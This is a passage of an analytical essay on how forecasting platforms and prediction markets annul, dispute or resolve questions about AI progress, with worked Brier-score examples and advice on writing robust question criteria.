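Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their models that poses systemic risk, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They have to update the report if something seriously undermines that explanation. The code's examples include developments that make earlier evaluations less valid and major improvements in evaluation methods. For their most capable models, signatories also have to send an update at least every six months,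 with some exceptions. When they set risk thresholds, they have to leave a safety margin for the limits of their tests.

These rules would make it hard for a signatory to keep citing a test that every new model passes even though a better test exists. They help less if every available test has saturated, because the best existing method may still be uninformative. The full reports go to the AI Office, so a forecaster might not learn that a company had replaced its evidence.

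The California law SB 53 has required large AI developers since January 2026 to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This guards against silent changes, but a developer can still openly weaken a threshold. Calvin also criticised Anthropic for writing a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. Amodei defended this, too, as necessary flexibility.

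Chan and Huamani report that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. A company can still invite outside reviewers, who could point out that a test has saturated. They would need access to the test results and permission to publish the finding, and METR's experience suggests that a company may grant access but restrict publication.

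## Annulled, ambiguous or resolved anyway: how platforms decide and what it does to track records

A forecasting platform can close a question and score nobody, an option that an AI company with an unusable test result doesn't have. This takes credit away from forecasters who were right and spares those who were wrong a bad score. If questions with one answer are closed this way more often than questions with the other, it can also distort the record of everyone who took part.

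### How Metaculus decides

Metaculus has two labels for questions it closes without scoring. Administrators resolve a question as ambiguous when they can't establish what happened, and annul it when the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them. Until April 2023, the platform used "Ambiguous" for both.

One of Metaculus' examples of an ambiguous question asked whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv before the end of 2022. Some had clearly entered, and probably more than 100, but the administrators found no clear evidence of the number. Another question asked for the average 2022 price of a ransomware kit, software for locking a victim's files and demanding payment. It relied on a regular Microsoft report, but Microsoft left the figure out that year, and the administrators could not find it anywhere else.

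Metaculus gives several common reasons for annulment:

- The criteria are incomplete. A question about Substack's Google Trends index at the end of 2022 did not specify a date range, and the index changes with the range that a user selects.
- An unstated assumption fails, for example that a source will keep its method or that an organisation will report on an event.
- The criteria offer no practical way to reach one of the answers.

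The last reason applies when one outcome is much easier to establish than the other. For example, one question was whether any prediction market would cause its users to lose at least $1 million before 2023. A single credible report could have established a Yes, but a No would have required what Metaculus calls "an absurd amount of research". If the administrators resolved such questions Yes when they found a report and annulled them otherwise, nobody could lose by forecasting 99%. Metaculus therefore annuls them even if the event happens. Accurate forecasters lose their score on that question, but the policy stops people from gaining points by predicting how the administrators will behave.

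The general argument for closing questions unscored is fairness. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, in which forecasters agree on how the platform will judge their accuracy. If two careful readers reasonably interpret a question differently, one will probably get a bad score "through no fault of their own". The community forecast also becomes hard to use because it combines answers to two different questions.

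When a source disappears or contains errors, the administrators try to replace it with a functional equivalent, but may annul the question instead. When a source changes its method, they accept the new figures if they judge the change to be minor. If they judge it to be substantial, they generally look for figures produced by the old method, or for another credible source with similar estimates, and annul the question if they find neither. Question writers can override these defaults in the criteria.

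Applying the rules to cases from earlier sections takes a lot of judgement. The Census Bureau substantially changed its survey question about AI use and ended the old series, so a forecasting question about the old measure would need another source or an annulment. METR's version 1.1 is harder to classify. METR called the change slight, which suggests using the new figures, but it was large enough to reverse the answer to the three-hour question about GPT-5.

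Metaculus can also reverse a resolution that was wrong given the information available at the time. A Yes on OpenAI's revenue exceeding $60 billion in September would probably stand under that rule, because the correction came nine days after the first report and a resolver who relied on that report had not misread the evidence. The answer would change only if the question had its own rule about later corrections.

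The labels "annulled" and "ambiguous" do not cleanly separate failed sources from badly written questions. Metaculus lists an unavailable data source among the reasons for an ambiguous resolution, but its policy on defunct sources mentions annulment. Forecasters receive no score either way, but anyone who counts only annulments to measure how often sources fail will miss the failures labeled ambiguous.

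### When a platform has to pay somebody

A prediction market has taken money from both sides, so it can't leave a question without a result. In February 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket had to decide whether the rapper Cardi B had "performed" at the Super Bowl. According to the law firm Steptoe, she danced and mouthed lyrics in the background of Bad Bunny's halftime show, without a microphone. Trading on who would perform had reached $47.3 million on Kalshi and over $10 million on Polymarket.

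Polymarket resolved its market Yes. Kalshi's rules excluded people who danced or appeared on stage without singing or playing an instrument, but it was unclear whether Cardi B had sung. Kalshi used a clause giving it sole discretion when its rules do not settle an ambiguity. It froze trading and paid the last traded price, 26 cents per Yes share and 74 cents per No share. A trader who had backed Yes complained to the CFTC, the US regulator, and sought about $3,700. The CFTC distanced itself from the dispute and pointed out that the platforms write their own rulebooks.

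The two decisions would also give a forecaster different scores. A forecaster who gave a performance a 90% chance would receive a Brier score of 0.01 under Polymarket's verdict. Kalshi's settlement has no Yes or No to score, but treating the 26 cents as the outcome would give a score of (0.9 − 0.26)² ≈ 0.41.

Polymarket users vote on disputed results. People with more tokens have more votes, and a voter may own shares in the same market. Each winning share normally pays a dollar, but voters can split the payout equally if neither answer fits. On Manifold, the question writer can choose "N/A", which reverses every trade.

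To compare these decisions, consider three traders in one market. Ann bought a Yes share at 60 cents, Ben bought a No share at 40 cents, and both kept their shares. Cleo bought a Yes share at 20 cents and sold it at 60 cents before the dispute began.

| Decision | Ann | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +40¢ | −40¢ | +40¢ |
| No | −60¢ | +60¢ | +40¢ |
| Last price, with Yes at 26¢ | −34¢ | +34¢ | +40¢ |
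| Equal split | −10¢ | +10¢ | +40¢ |
| N/A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Paying the last price helps whoever held the side that traders favoured just before the freeze. This is a reasonable compromise if the price reflects an informed guess about the ruling, but in a thinly traded market a few late trades could change everyone's payout. An equal split ignores the evidence, so it helps people who bought the less likely side at a low price. N/A takes 40 cents from Cleo, who correctly predicted that the price would rise and had already left the market, so it is less neutral than it looks.

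### How a refund can become a free bet

The Manifold user dreev used this clawback as one of several arguments against N/A in *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*. The more serious objection is that N/A can be a way to cheat. In dreev's example, somebody creates a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bets everything on Yes. The creator wins if aliens arrive, and otherwise starts a debate about whether "aliens" had to be extraterrestrial and suggests that the fairest solution is to give everyone their money back.

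An ordinary trader can attempt a milder version. JoshuaWilkes, who commented on the essay, described a trader who notices an ambiguity and keeps quiet about it. The trader buys the side with the larger payout and demands N/A if the ruling goes the other way. Suppose that side costs 20 cents and really has a 20% chance of winning. The expected profit per share is normally zero:

0.2 × 80¢ − 0.8 × 20¢ = 0

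If complaints succeed in half of the cases in which the trader would have lost, the expected profit becomes

0.2 × 80¢ − 0.8 × 0.5 × 20¢ = 8¢

or 40% of the price of the share. This profit comes from other traders, who would have won those bets without the refund.

Dreev thinks N/A can be right if the criteria provided for it in advance, or if a mistake in the criteria would make any answer unfair to some traders. As a rule of thumb, N/A may be the least unfair choice if the ambiguity was equally likely to arise whatever the true answer. Dreev often prefers to resolve an unclear case to a probability. For example, a Yes share might pay 75 cents if the event mostly happened. This keeps some of the market's information, but someone still has to choose the probability.

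The same conflict of interest is less direct on Metaculus, because administrators decide and nobody has a stake to recover. But forecasters who predicted badly on a question still benefit if Metaculus annuls it, so they have a reason to argue that the question's criteria were unclear.

### Three annulled questions about AI

On 24 March 2024, *How many METR tasks will be completed before 2025?* (romeodean, 2024) offered forecasters nine possible answers, including 4, 5 and 6. The small numbers suggest a short, fixed list of tasks. Metaculus annulled the question on 1 January 2025, the day after it closed. By then METR was moving to the much larger set of tasks behind its time horizon, and there may have been nobody still keeping the count the question needed. Only eight people had made forecasts, so the annulment affected few track records.

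A more popular question was when an AI program would be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts. It opened on 24 April 2021 and could have stayed open until the end of 2299. At one point Metaculus (2021) showed 172 forecasters with a median of 2031, and half of the community's probability lay between 2026 and 2043. By the time Metaculus annulled the question, it had 185 forecasters and a community estimate of August 2032.

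Metaculus itself was the source for this question. Since 2021, it has replaced the points it used to score forecasters with other scores, and in November 2024 it discontinued the Metaculus Prediction. Criteria tied to either would have lost their meaning, which is a plausible reason for the annulment.

"Better than humans" also depends on which humans and which programs one compares. In Metaculus's early 2026 tournament, the combined forecasts of ten professionals beat those of the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to chance. But when compared individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. From the same tournament, a resolver could call the contest nearly even or a clear human win.

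The third question was Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024). It concerned models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and had a deadline at the start of 2026. The 31 forecasters put the chance at 90%, but Metaculus annulled the question.

The probable cause is that on 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked a 2023 executive order that had required developers to report models trained with more than that amount of computation. Metaculus' *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024) resolved Yes the same day. Forecasters had given an 89% chance that the order would be revoked or materially amended before November 2028.

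Without the reporting rule, the government had much less reason to make a finding about any model. A literal resolver could have waited until 2026 and answered No if no finding had appeared, which would have given a 90% forecast a Brier score of 0.81. Annulment is fairer to people who were predicting how much computation companies would use. It is less fair to a forecaster who gave a low probability because they had noticed that the order might not survive, since they would get no credit for being right about the politics.

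### An automated resolver that rarely annuls

AI may soon take over some of these decisions. Metaculus forecasters have given a 70% chance that AI will resolve questions on the platform by 2030. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that writes and resolves questions.

In autumn 2025, AI agents wrote 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts. Other agents checked the questions for quality and clarity and removed duplicates, which left 1,499 questions with answers due between 15 October and 31 December. In January 2026, three agents running Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer. Their answers differed on 131 questions, which an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 then decided.

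The system resolved 436 questions Yes and 1,058 No, and annulled five. All five came from Claude. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed those sources.

An expert forecaster then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, taking an average of 13 minutes each. The expert found that three should be annulled because data were unavailable. The US government shutdown had stopped one set of data, and in the other two cases the permitted sources did not publish the figure. The automated resolver had annulled one of the three and answered the other two. It had also resolved two more questions incorrectly.

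Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their questions need annulment. They start by treating every possible rate as equally likely, which for k annulments in n questions gives

(k + 1) / (n + 2) = (3 + 1) / (100 + 2) ≈ 3.9%

with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. They compare this with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus and say that their system exceeds the platform's rate of clear questions. Their interval includes 8%, so the sample does not establish a difference. They also built the system, and do not explain how they arrived at the 8%.

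The comparison also depends on which Metaculus questions are chosen. In the platform's early 2026 bot tournament, 30 of 327 questions (about 9%) were left unscored because they were annulled. Professionals received roughly 100 questions in that tournament and in each of two earlier ones, and between one and four were dropped each time for such reasons. Metaculus also hosts questions that run for years, whereas the generated ones ended within about three months, so their sources had less time to fail.

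The missed annulments are a bigger worry than the rate. If the hand-checked sample is representative, about 45 of the 1,499 questions needed annulment, but the resolver annulled only five. The sample is small, so 45 is a rough estimate, but the resolver's low count still isn't evidence that nearly every question was sound.

Such mistakes may favour one answer over the other. A resolver that finds no report of an event may answer No, even if newspapers would rarely cover that kind of event. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-linked people or organisations to a sanctions list under particular orders. The Gemini agents got it wrong because answering it required searching the government's database. Another question concerned grants that a government department might list on its website during a particular period. Gemini looked at the current page and its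 "last updated" date, while Claude sometimes found archived copies from the period and sometimes recognised that it could not verify the answer.

Bosse and colleagues used the resolved questions to compare forecasting models, and Gemini 3 Pro had the best Brier score at 0.134, ahead of GPT-5 at 0.149. Other copies of Gemini did most of the grading, which creates some of the circularity that affected research with Perspective. If the forecaster and the resolver both treat an absence of news as a No, the forecaster gets a good score even when that answer is wrong.

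The wrong answers alone are unlikely to explain Gemini's lead. If two models' forecasts on a question are 10 percentage points apart, changing the answer from Yes to No changes the difference between their Brier scores by 0.2. With two wrong answers per 100 questions, the average difference changes by at most 0.004, about a quarter of Gemini's 0.015 lead. The missed annulments and larger disagreements between the models could add to this, but only if their effects mostly favoured Gemini.

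### How annulment can reverse a ranking

Even correct annulments can distort a track record if they are more common for one answer than the other. In a hypothetical set of 100 questions about whether AI will master various benchmarks, 50 would resolve Yes if none were annulled. For 20 of those 50, the maintainer retires the benchmark after models master it but before the resolver can read a final score, so the platform annuls the question. That leaves 30 questions that resolve Yes and 50 that resolve No.

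One forecaster says 50% every time, which matches how often AI really succeeded. Another always says 37.5%. On the 80 remaining questions, the second forecaster's Brier score is

(30 × 0.625² + 50 × 0.375²) / 80 ≈ 0.234

and the scores compare as follows:

| Forecast | The 80 scored questions | All 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Always 37.5% | 0.234 | 0.266 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The platform would rank the 37.5% forecaster first, although the 50% forecaster did better on the full set. Someone studying the record would also see that events forecast at 50% happened only 37.5% of the time, and might conclude that the forecaster overestimated AI progress.

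An annulled question adds nothing to anyone's score, so the best forecast is the probability of Yes given that the question resolves. If r(Yes) is the share of true Yes questions that resolve, and r(No) is the same share for No, then

P(Yes | resolves) = P(Yes) × r(Yes) / [P(Yes) × r(Yes) + P(No) × r(No)]

= 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.375

When r(Yes) and r(No) are equal, they cancel and the best forecast is again 50%. Dreev's rule of thumb depends on this condition. Annulling 10 questions of each kind would leave 40 Yes and 40 No, and the honest forecaster would lose only some sample size.

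A forecaster who understands the scoring will therefore give 37.5%. But a reader who wants to know how likely AI is to master a benchmark needs the 50% figure, and the 37.5% will mislead them unless the forecaster explains the adjustment.

Real annulment rates are usually lower than the 20% in this example. If the platform annulled 8 of the 100 questions, and all 8 would have resolved Yes, the best constant forecast would be 42/92, or 45.7%. It would beat a constant 50% forecast by only 0.002. The effect is probably small over a large and varied set of questions, but it could be much larger for AI benchmarks, because maintainers often retire a test when models do well on it.

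In one extreme case, the list of candidates in a Manifold market on the 2024 US presidential election was fixed before Joe Biden withdrew, and nobody could add Kamala Harris, as the user travis recalled in the comments on dreev's essay. The moderators decided to resolve the market N/A only if Harris won, and changed its title to match.

If Donald Trump had a 50% chance of winning, Harris 49% and everyone else 1%, Trump's chance given that the market resolved was 50/51, or about 98%. A price near 98% would be correct for traders but useless as an estimate of his chance of winning the election. Readers could at least see the condition in the new title, whereas they get no such notice before an unexpected annulment.

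Readers can check how much annulled questions might affect a track record by scoring them all as No, then all as Yes. In the example with 20 annulments, the forecaster who always says 37.5% would average 0.216 over all 100 questions if every annulled one had been No, and 0.266 if every one had been Yes. The forecaster who always says 50% would average 0.250 in both cases, so the annulled questions could change which of them ranks first. Readers could narrow the range of possible scores if platforms published the probable answer with each annulment.

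### Whether to resolve by evident intent

Platforms could instead resolve more of these questions according to what the writer evidently meant. This keeps forecasts in the record and avoids the bias that arises when successful models cause a benchmark's retirement. It also gives forecasters more reason to research carefully, since a technical fault is less likely to void their forecasts.

Sometimes the intended meaning of a question is obvious. Another Manifold market asked whether the Washington Wizards would beat the Detroit Pistons on a particular night, but Detroit was playing the Golden State Warriors, who won. Traders had recognised the typing error and pushed the probability up, and the market resolved Yes without a dispute. Resolving it N/A would have protected only people who hoped to profit from the error.

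But people can be equally sure of different readings of a question's intent. The racehorse Forte withdrew on the morning of the 2023 Kentucky Derby, and two Manifold users disagreed about how to resolve a market on whether it would win. Travis thought the market should resolve N/A because bettors on horse races usually get their money back when a horse doesn't run. Primer thought a horse that did not run had clearly not won. Each relied on a convention the other did not assume, and the market's wording alone could not settle the disagreement.

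The same problem arises if a question asks whether any model will score 95% on a benchmark by the end of 2027 and the maintainer retires the benchmark when the best score is 93%. A resolver would go too far by answering Yes on the grounds that the writer wanted to know about AI's ability and models would soon have passed 95%. Faulty problems can hold scores well below 100%, as they did on SWE-bench Verified, so the last two points might never have come. If the test is still available, the resolver can have somebody run a newer model on it, which gives much better evidence than extrapolation.

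A resolver can often avoid guessing the writer's intention by listing the reasonable readings and substitutes and checking whether they give the same answer. For the MATH forecast, the full test and the 500-problem subset give the same verdict, so the missing copy is no reason to annul. For the question about 85% on ARC-AGI-3, the two test setups give opposite answers. If the criteria don't favour either setup, Metaculus' fairness argument applies and annulment is the better choice.

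This approach still leaves some bias, because a question is most likely to have conflicting answers when the result is close to its threshold. The remaining record would contain a larger share of easy cases and make forecasters look more accurate than they were. This distorts the record less than removing only the successes, and the resolver can reduce the bias by publishing the answer under each reading when annulling the question.

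## Writing questions that survive the loss or revision of their source

Many of the disputes described so far would have been easier to settle before anyone knew the answer. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, Metaculus asks writers to use figures that a reliable publisher releases regularly, and to specify alternatives unless they are sure the source will still be available when the question resolves. It also asks them to plan for a source that stops publishing and for outcomes on the edge of the criteria.

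It recommends a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock: could a clairvoyant say definitively whether the outcome met the criteria? Question writers can also use the test to find a missing fallback clause, by imagining a future without the source. For example, if Arena's website shut down permanently on 31 December, a clairvoyant could identify the winner of a market on its leaderboard only if the market's rules covered a closure.

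Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, so a long list of substitute sources may keep a question off the platform. It also strongly discourages changing a question once forecasting has begun. A fallback clause therefore has to be short and in place from the start.

### What Arena markets do if the leaderboard closes

Polymarket's markets on Arena's text leaderboard treat a temporary outage alike. The market stays open until the site returns, and the company markets then use the first reading after that. For a permanent closure, the rules differ:

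- The year-end market on the best company would use "another resolution source", which Polymarket does not specify.
- The December market would resolve to "Other", according to a summary in DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026).
- A market on whether any model will reach a given score by the end of 2026 would resolve No, according to the copy of its rules in Polymarket Explorer's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*.

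Switching to another source keeps the question close to what people want to know, but postpones the most important choice, which is what source to use. In November, Google led Arena's text leaderboard while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index. If Arena had closed then, the choice of substitute could have decided which traders got paid.

Resolving No removes that choice and turns a closure into something traders can forecast. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a model will reach the score if Arena stays open, and a 5% chance that Arena closes for good before any model does. The probability of Yes is then

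0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57

The three-point difference hardly matters over a few months. Over ten years, the chance of closure might be 30%, and the same calculation gives 42%. Anyone who read that price as a forecast of AI progress would be too pessimistic. The rule also gives an advantage to anyone at Arena who knows about a closure early.

Arena's own votes would be a closer substitute than another company's index. In its leaderboard policy, LMArena (2025) promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, so that others could reproduce it. A fallback clause could require the resolver to recalculate the ranking from the last published votes. But the public data may be incomplete, since andreferretti found a top-ten model missing from Arena's dataset.

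None of these clauses covers a change of method. In January 2026, Arena began filtering votes more consistently. It reported that the rankings changed minimally, but that scores could shift more for models with few votes. A market open at the time used the new figures. This approach is easy to administer, but traders bear the risk that Arena will change its calculation.

### How the wording of the Arena markets grew

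Polymarket runs separate markets for Arena's rankings with and without style control, because the adjustment can change the winner. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how it works. LMSYS, the group then running the leaderboard, added differences in style to the statistical model that produces the ratings:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × (difference in style)

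The fitting procedure estimates the models' strengths together with γ, the effect of four style features: the answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers by their total, then normalises the result. Before normalisation, a length of 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 500 counts as about 0.02, and 40 against 20 as 0.33.

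Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249 compared with 0.031 for lists. If two models were equally strong, the one whose answer was one unit longer on the normalised scale would win about 56% of the votes. Controlling for all four features moved Grok-2-mini down from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus up from 16th to 10th.

The adjusted ranking is not necessarily more accurate. An answer may be longer because it explains its reasoning, and the adjustment can then remove some of the credit it earned for quality. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and said its method would change, so "style control on" can refer to different calculations at different times.

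Arena made style control its default ranking method between spring and late August 2025. A spring copy of the table on Hugging Face still showed the style-controlled rank in a second column, with Grok 3 third, although it shared first place in the ordinary ranking. On 26 August, Arena returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary method as an exception while it studied how style affects search. A market that opened in spring and referred only to "the leaderboard" could have changed meaning before it closed.

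Polymarket's rules gradually became more specific. Mousterou (2025) noted in January that a tie would go to the company whose name came first alphabetically. The later wording survives in copies, including Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September? (Style Control On)*, *Which company has top AI model end of December? (Style Control On)* and *Which company has the best AI model end of March?*, and Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has top AI model end of June? (Style Control On)*.

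| Reading date | Deciding figure | Style control | If companies tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Score | On | Alphabet |
| 31 December 2025 | Score | "Default (style control on)" | Alphabet |
| 31 March 2026 | Score | Off | Alphabet |
| 30 June 2026 | Rank | On | Unrounded score, then alphabet |
| 31 December 2026 | Rank | Off | Unrounded score, then alphabet |

The December 2025 wording specified both "default" and "style control on", which happened to be equivalent. If Arena had changed its default before the reading, the resolver would have had to choose between the two. The other versions avoid this by specifying only the style control setting.

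An alphabetical tie-break is arbitrary, but nobody can influence it and everyone knows it in advance. However, a displayed tie may only be the result of rounding. If Anthropic had 1,526.6 and Google 1,527.4, both would appear as 1,527 and the market would resolve to Anthropic. Comparing unrounded scores would resolve it to Google, but the resolver would have to find the data behind the page.

The choice between rank and score mattered more while Arena let models with overlapping confidence intervals share a rank. Arena expected more ties in July 2025, when a new weighting of votes widened the intervals. Around the start of 2026, Arena ended shared ranks with its *Ranking Method*. Since then, the company with the highest rank has also had the highest score, so Polymarket's later move from score to rank should rarely change the winner. The tie-break would matter again if Arena brought back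 shared ranks.

According to DeFi Rate, Kalshi's contracts use "Rank (UB)", the label for the old shared ranks. Arena still publishes the equivalent figure as the better end of each model's range of plausible ranks, but a resolver who read the main rank column would get a different number.

The two exchanges can also disagree because they list different outcomes. Polymarket's contracts cover companies, while Kalshi's cover particular models. In July, September and October 2026, every model listed on Kalshi lost, although Polymarket had a winning company each time. A list of models fixed in advance can omit a new model, and only an option for "any other model" would cover it.

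Question writers keep having to account for changes at Arena. Arena's *Product Changelog* records the launch on 30 July of AutoEvals, which rank models without new votes, using software trained on users' past preferences. Polymarket's December rules exclude models marked AutoEval. A writer in early 2026 could hardly have anticipated that exception, but could have required that a model's rating come from human votes.

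### Rewriting a question about a 24-hour time horizon

METR has warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable, a range that includes the threshold in "Will an AI exceed a 24-hour time horizon by 2027?" The question sounds precise because it contains a number and a year, and somebody drafting it in April 2026, shortly after METR corrected its calculations, would not yet have seen the warning.

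The writer should first name METR as the publisher and its 50% time horizon as the measurement. This rules out developers' own estimates and the much shorter 80% horizon. But the question is then about what METR reports, and METR may not test the strongest model.

METR's estimates for the same model have differed by more than half between versions, so the draft also needs to specify "Time Horizon 1.1, as corrected on 3 March 2026". This keeps a new set of tasks from changing the answer unnoticed. Specifying the version has a bigger drawback here than in most questions, because the tasks in version 1.1 were too short to measure a 24-hour horizon reliably. A writer who specifies a version should first check that it can measure the question's threshold, or else allow for a successor version.

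"By 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. The draft could require a model released before 1 January 2027 and a reading of METR's page at noon UTC on 31 January. The extra month would give METR time to test models released in December. But forecasters would have to wait longer for their scores, and METR may change the page during that month.

The draft could specify the test setup, which determined whether GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% or 100% on ARC-AGI-3. It could accept only runs that METR itself conducts in its standard setup. That would prevent a developer from producing a Yes with a specially adapted setup, but it might exclude the setup that best shows what the model can do. The draft could also use the point estimate even if the confidence interval includes 24 hours.

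The draft should also say how to handle revisions. METR's March correction lowered some estimates by up to 20%, which would reduce a model's estimate from 26 hours to 20.8. If the question resolves on whatever figure METR shows at the reading time, corrections made by then count and later ones don't reopen the question. The drawback is that the wrong answer stands if METR discovers a mistake afterward, in February for example.

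Ranked substitutes are useful if version 1.1 disappears or METR considers it unreliable near 24 hours. The resolver could use METR's successor version, then the latest published reanalysis of METR's data. The reanalysis would help only if METR had stopped publishing, because no statistical method can make up for a lack of long tasks. Fixing the order in advance stops anyone from choosing a substitute because it gives the answer they want.

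The price of substitutes is a forecast that mixes several questions. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that version 1.1 will settle the question, with a 10% chance of Yes in that case. They see a 45% chance that the successor will, with a 60% chance of Yes, and a 5% chance of annulment. Since an annulled question leaves everyone unscored, the best forecast is

(0.50 × 0.10 + 0.45 × 0.60) / 0.95 ≈ 34%

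A reader who sees only 34% cannot tell that the forecaster gives 60% for the version of the measurement with enough long tasks. The forecaster could explain this in a comment, or the platform could ask about each version separately.

Finally, the draft needs someone to decide anything it leaves open. Metaculus generally reserves this role for its administrators, while on another platform the writer could choose a person with no stake in the result. Having a decider prevents endless argument, but Gil points out in *Types of specification problems in forecasting* that forecasters then have to predict that person's judgement as well as the event. If money is involved, they may also worry that the decider has bet on the result.

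The complete version might read:

> Will METR report a 50% time horizon above 24 hours for an AI model released before 1 January 2027? The resolver will read METR's website at noon UTC on 31 January 2027 and use the highest point estimate from Time Horizon 1.1, including corrections since 3 March 2026. Corrections made after that reading will not change the answer. Only METR's own runs in its standard test setup count. If METR no longer publishes this version, or describes it as unreliable at 24 hours, the resolver will use METR's successor version or, failing that, the latest published reanalysis of METR's data. If none of these gives a usable estimate, the question will be annulled. Metaculus' administrators will decide any remaining point.

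METR's May warning would have triggered the first substitute. The tests it published in November include longer tasks, so the resolver could use them if METR presents them as replacing version 1.1. If METR presents them as a separate measurement, "successor version" becomes ambiguous and the administrators have to decide whether the tests qualify. The rewritten question still has a gap, but it is much smaller than the original's, and forecasters know who will decide.

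The longer text takes more effort to read, which matters on platforms where people forecast mainly out of interest. Metaculus suggests moving the details into fine print, as long as the title is not misleading. Gil also describes paying people to find flaws, which Polymarket has done with bounties of hundreds of dollars. If someone finds a flaw after forecasting has begun, the platform can close the old question to new forecasts, score it later on its original terms, and open an improved version.

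### The letter and the spirit of a question

A clause that removes all doubt about the answer can still make a question worse. *Systematizing Epistemics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, develops this objection by comparison with accounting. Accounting can rely on detailed rules, which are predictable but need constant additions as companies find loopholes, or on principles such as honesty and consistency, which adapt more easily but require trust in whoever applies them.

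According to the post, forecasters want a question to specify exactly what will count, while readers want an answer to what they had in mind. For example, a question meant to predict COVID-19 cases in early 2020 could end up predicting how quickly countries introduced tests.

In the comments on the post, its author criticised clauses that settle a question with the last value from the old method if the source closes or changes. METR's revision shows how such a clause could fail. Suppose somebody had asked in December 2025 whether METR would report a time horizon of at least eight hours during 2026. METR replaced version 1.0 in January, when that version's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes. The clause would have fixed the answer at No, although METR soon estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours.

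The post suggests that "the best published estimate" can be a better criterion than a number from one particular source. With this criterion, the question can still be resolved if a source closes, and the resolver can use a better measurement that did not exist when the question opened. But somebody has to decide which estimate is best, and forecasters may disagree with that decision.

A commenter replied that uncertainty about how a question will resolve does more harm than an occasional resolution that misses the question's intent. They had become less comfortable using Polymarket after it, in their view, changed the criteria of a market on a US election. They also doubted that flexible principles would work outside a small group of like-minded people.

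The author then defended the narrower position that intent should decide when the wording is ambiguous but should not override clear wording. The commenter objected that people disagree about what is clear. The narrower position also fits poorly with one of the post's examples, in which a discontinued source still shows an old value and recommends a replacement. The author favours the replacement even though the criteria clearly require the old source.

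A market on North Korean missiles, run by the exchange Tradesports, shows how strict wording can hurt traders. Its rules required the US Department of Defense to confirm that a test missile had left North Korean airspace. North Korea launched a missile, but the department would not confirm the details, so Tradesports resolved the market No. Gil thinks the loss fell mainly on traders, who seem to have assumed that confirmation would follow a launch. Their forecasts were still useful to anyone who wanted to know how likely a launch was. If traders had expected the department's silence, they would have bet correctly, but the price would have been a poor guide to the chance of a launch.

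The objection is convincing against clauses that freeze an obsolete number, but much weaker against ranked substitutes. A substitute chosen in advance can serve the question's purpose and still let forecasters know how the question will resolve. Over twenty years, though, even a good list may become obsolete, which strengthens the case for relying on a trusted decider.

### Asking a panel instead

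A question that a panel of experts resolves does not depend on one website. The panel could meet in 2027 and decide whether AI can do day-long tasks, using whatever evidence exists by then, including evidence that no single score captures.

Agreeing on a judge may not make a vague question clear. In 2016, two people bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured meat for less than $100 by the end of 2021. They later needed an arbiter to decide what "regularly" and "restaurant" meant. According to Gil, the arbiter was still unsure of the answer after ruling.

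Using a panel to resolve a question also changes what forecasters predict, from the event itself to the panel's judgment of it. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a panel of AI experts who forecast the technology's development. Its report originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the experts had estimated what percentage of LEAP's members would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of what had happened.

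These are different quantities. Suppose an expert expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to choose it otherwise. If the expert's own probability of rapid progress is 23%, the expected share is

0.23 × 0.85 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 35%

LEAP scored the answers by squared error, so this expert's best answer is 35%. An expert with the same view of the panel who answered 23% would personally put the chance of rapid progress at only about 5%, because (0.23 − 0.20) / (0.85 − 0.20) ≈ 0.05. Readers therefore cannot treat the published average as the experts' own probability without knowing what the experts believed about the panel.

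At least one participant admitted answering the wrong question, and others may have done the same. The description of the three scenarios ran to several pages, with no reminder of the question at the end. The institute corrected the wording of its report after readers pointed out the problem.

Asking about the panel also made sense. Anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts, even if people still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. Experts who are too stubborn to change their own views can also still make informative predictions about their colleagues. The mistake affects only one of 18 questions, so it does not undermine the whole survey.

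The remedy is to ask experts separately for their own probability of rapid progress and for a prediction of the panel's verdict. The probabilities would show what the experts believe about AI, though nobody may ever be able to score them, and the predictions would show how well the experts forecast the panel.

A panel of experts is a useful last resort when no measurement remains, and sometimes the best main source for a question that no benchmark can answer. The writer should choose the members in advance and specify what they will decide. Otherwise, one side can dispute the choice of experts, just as it could have disputed the choice of leaderboard.

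### Using several sources

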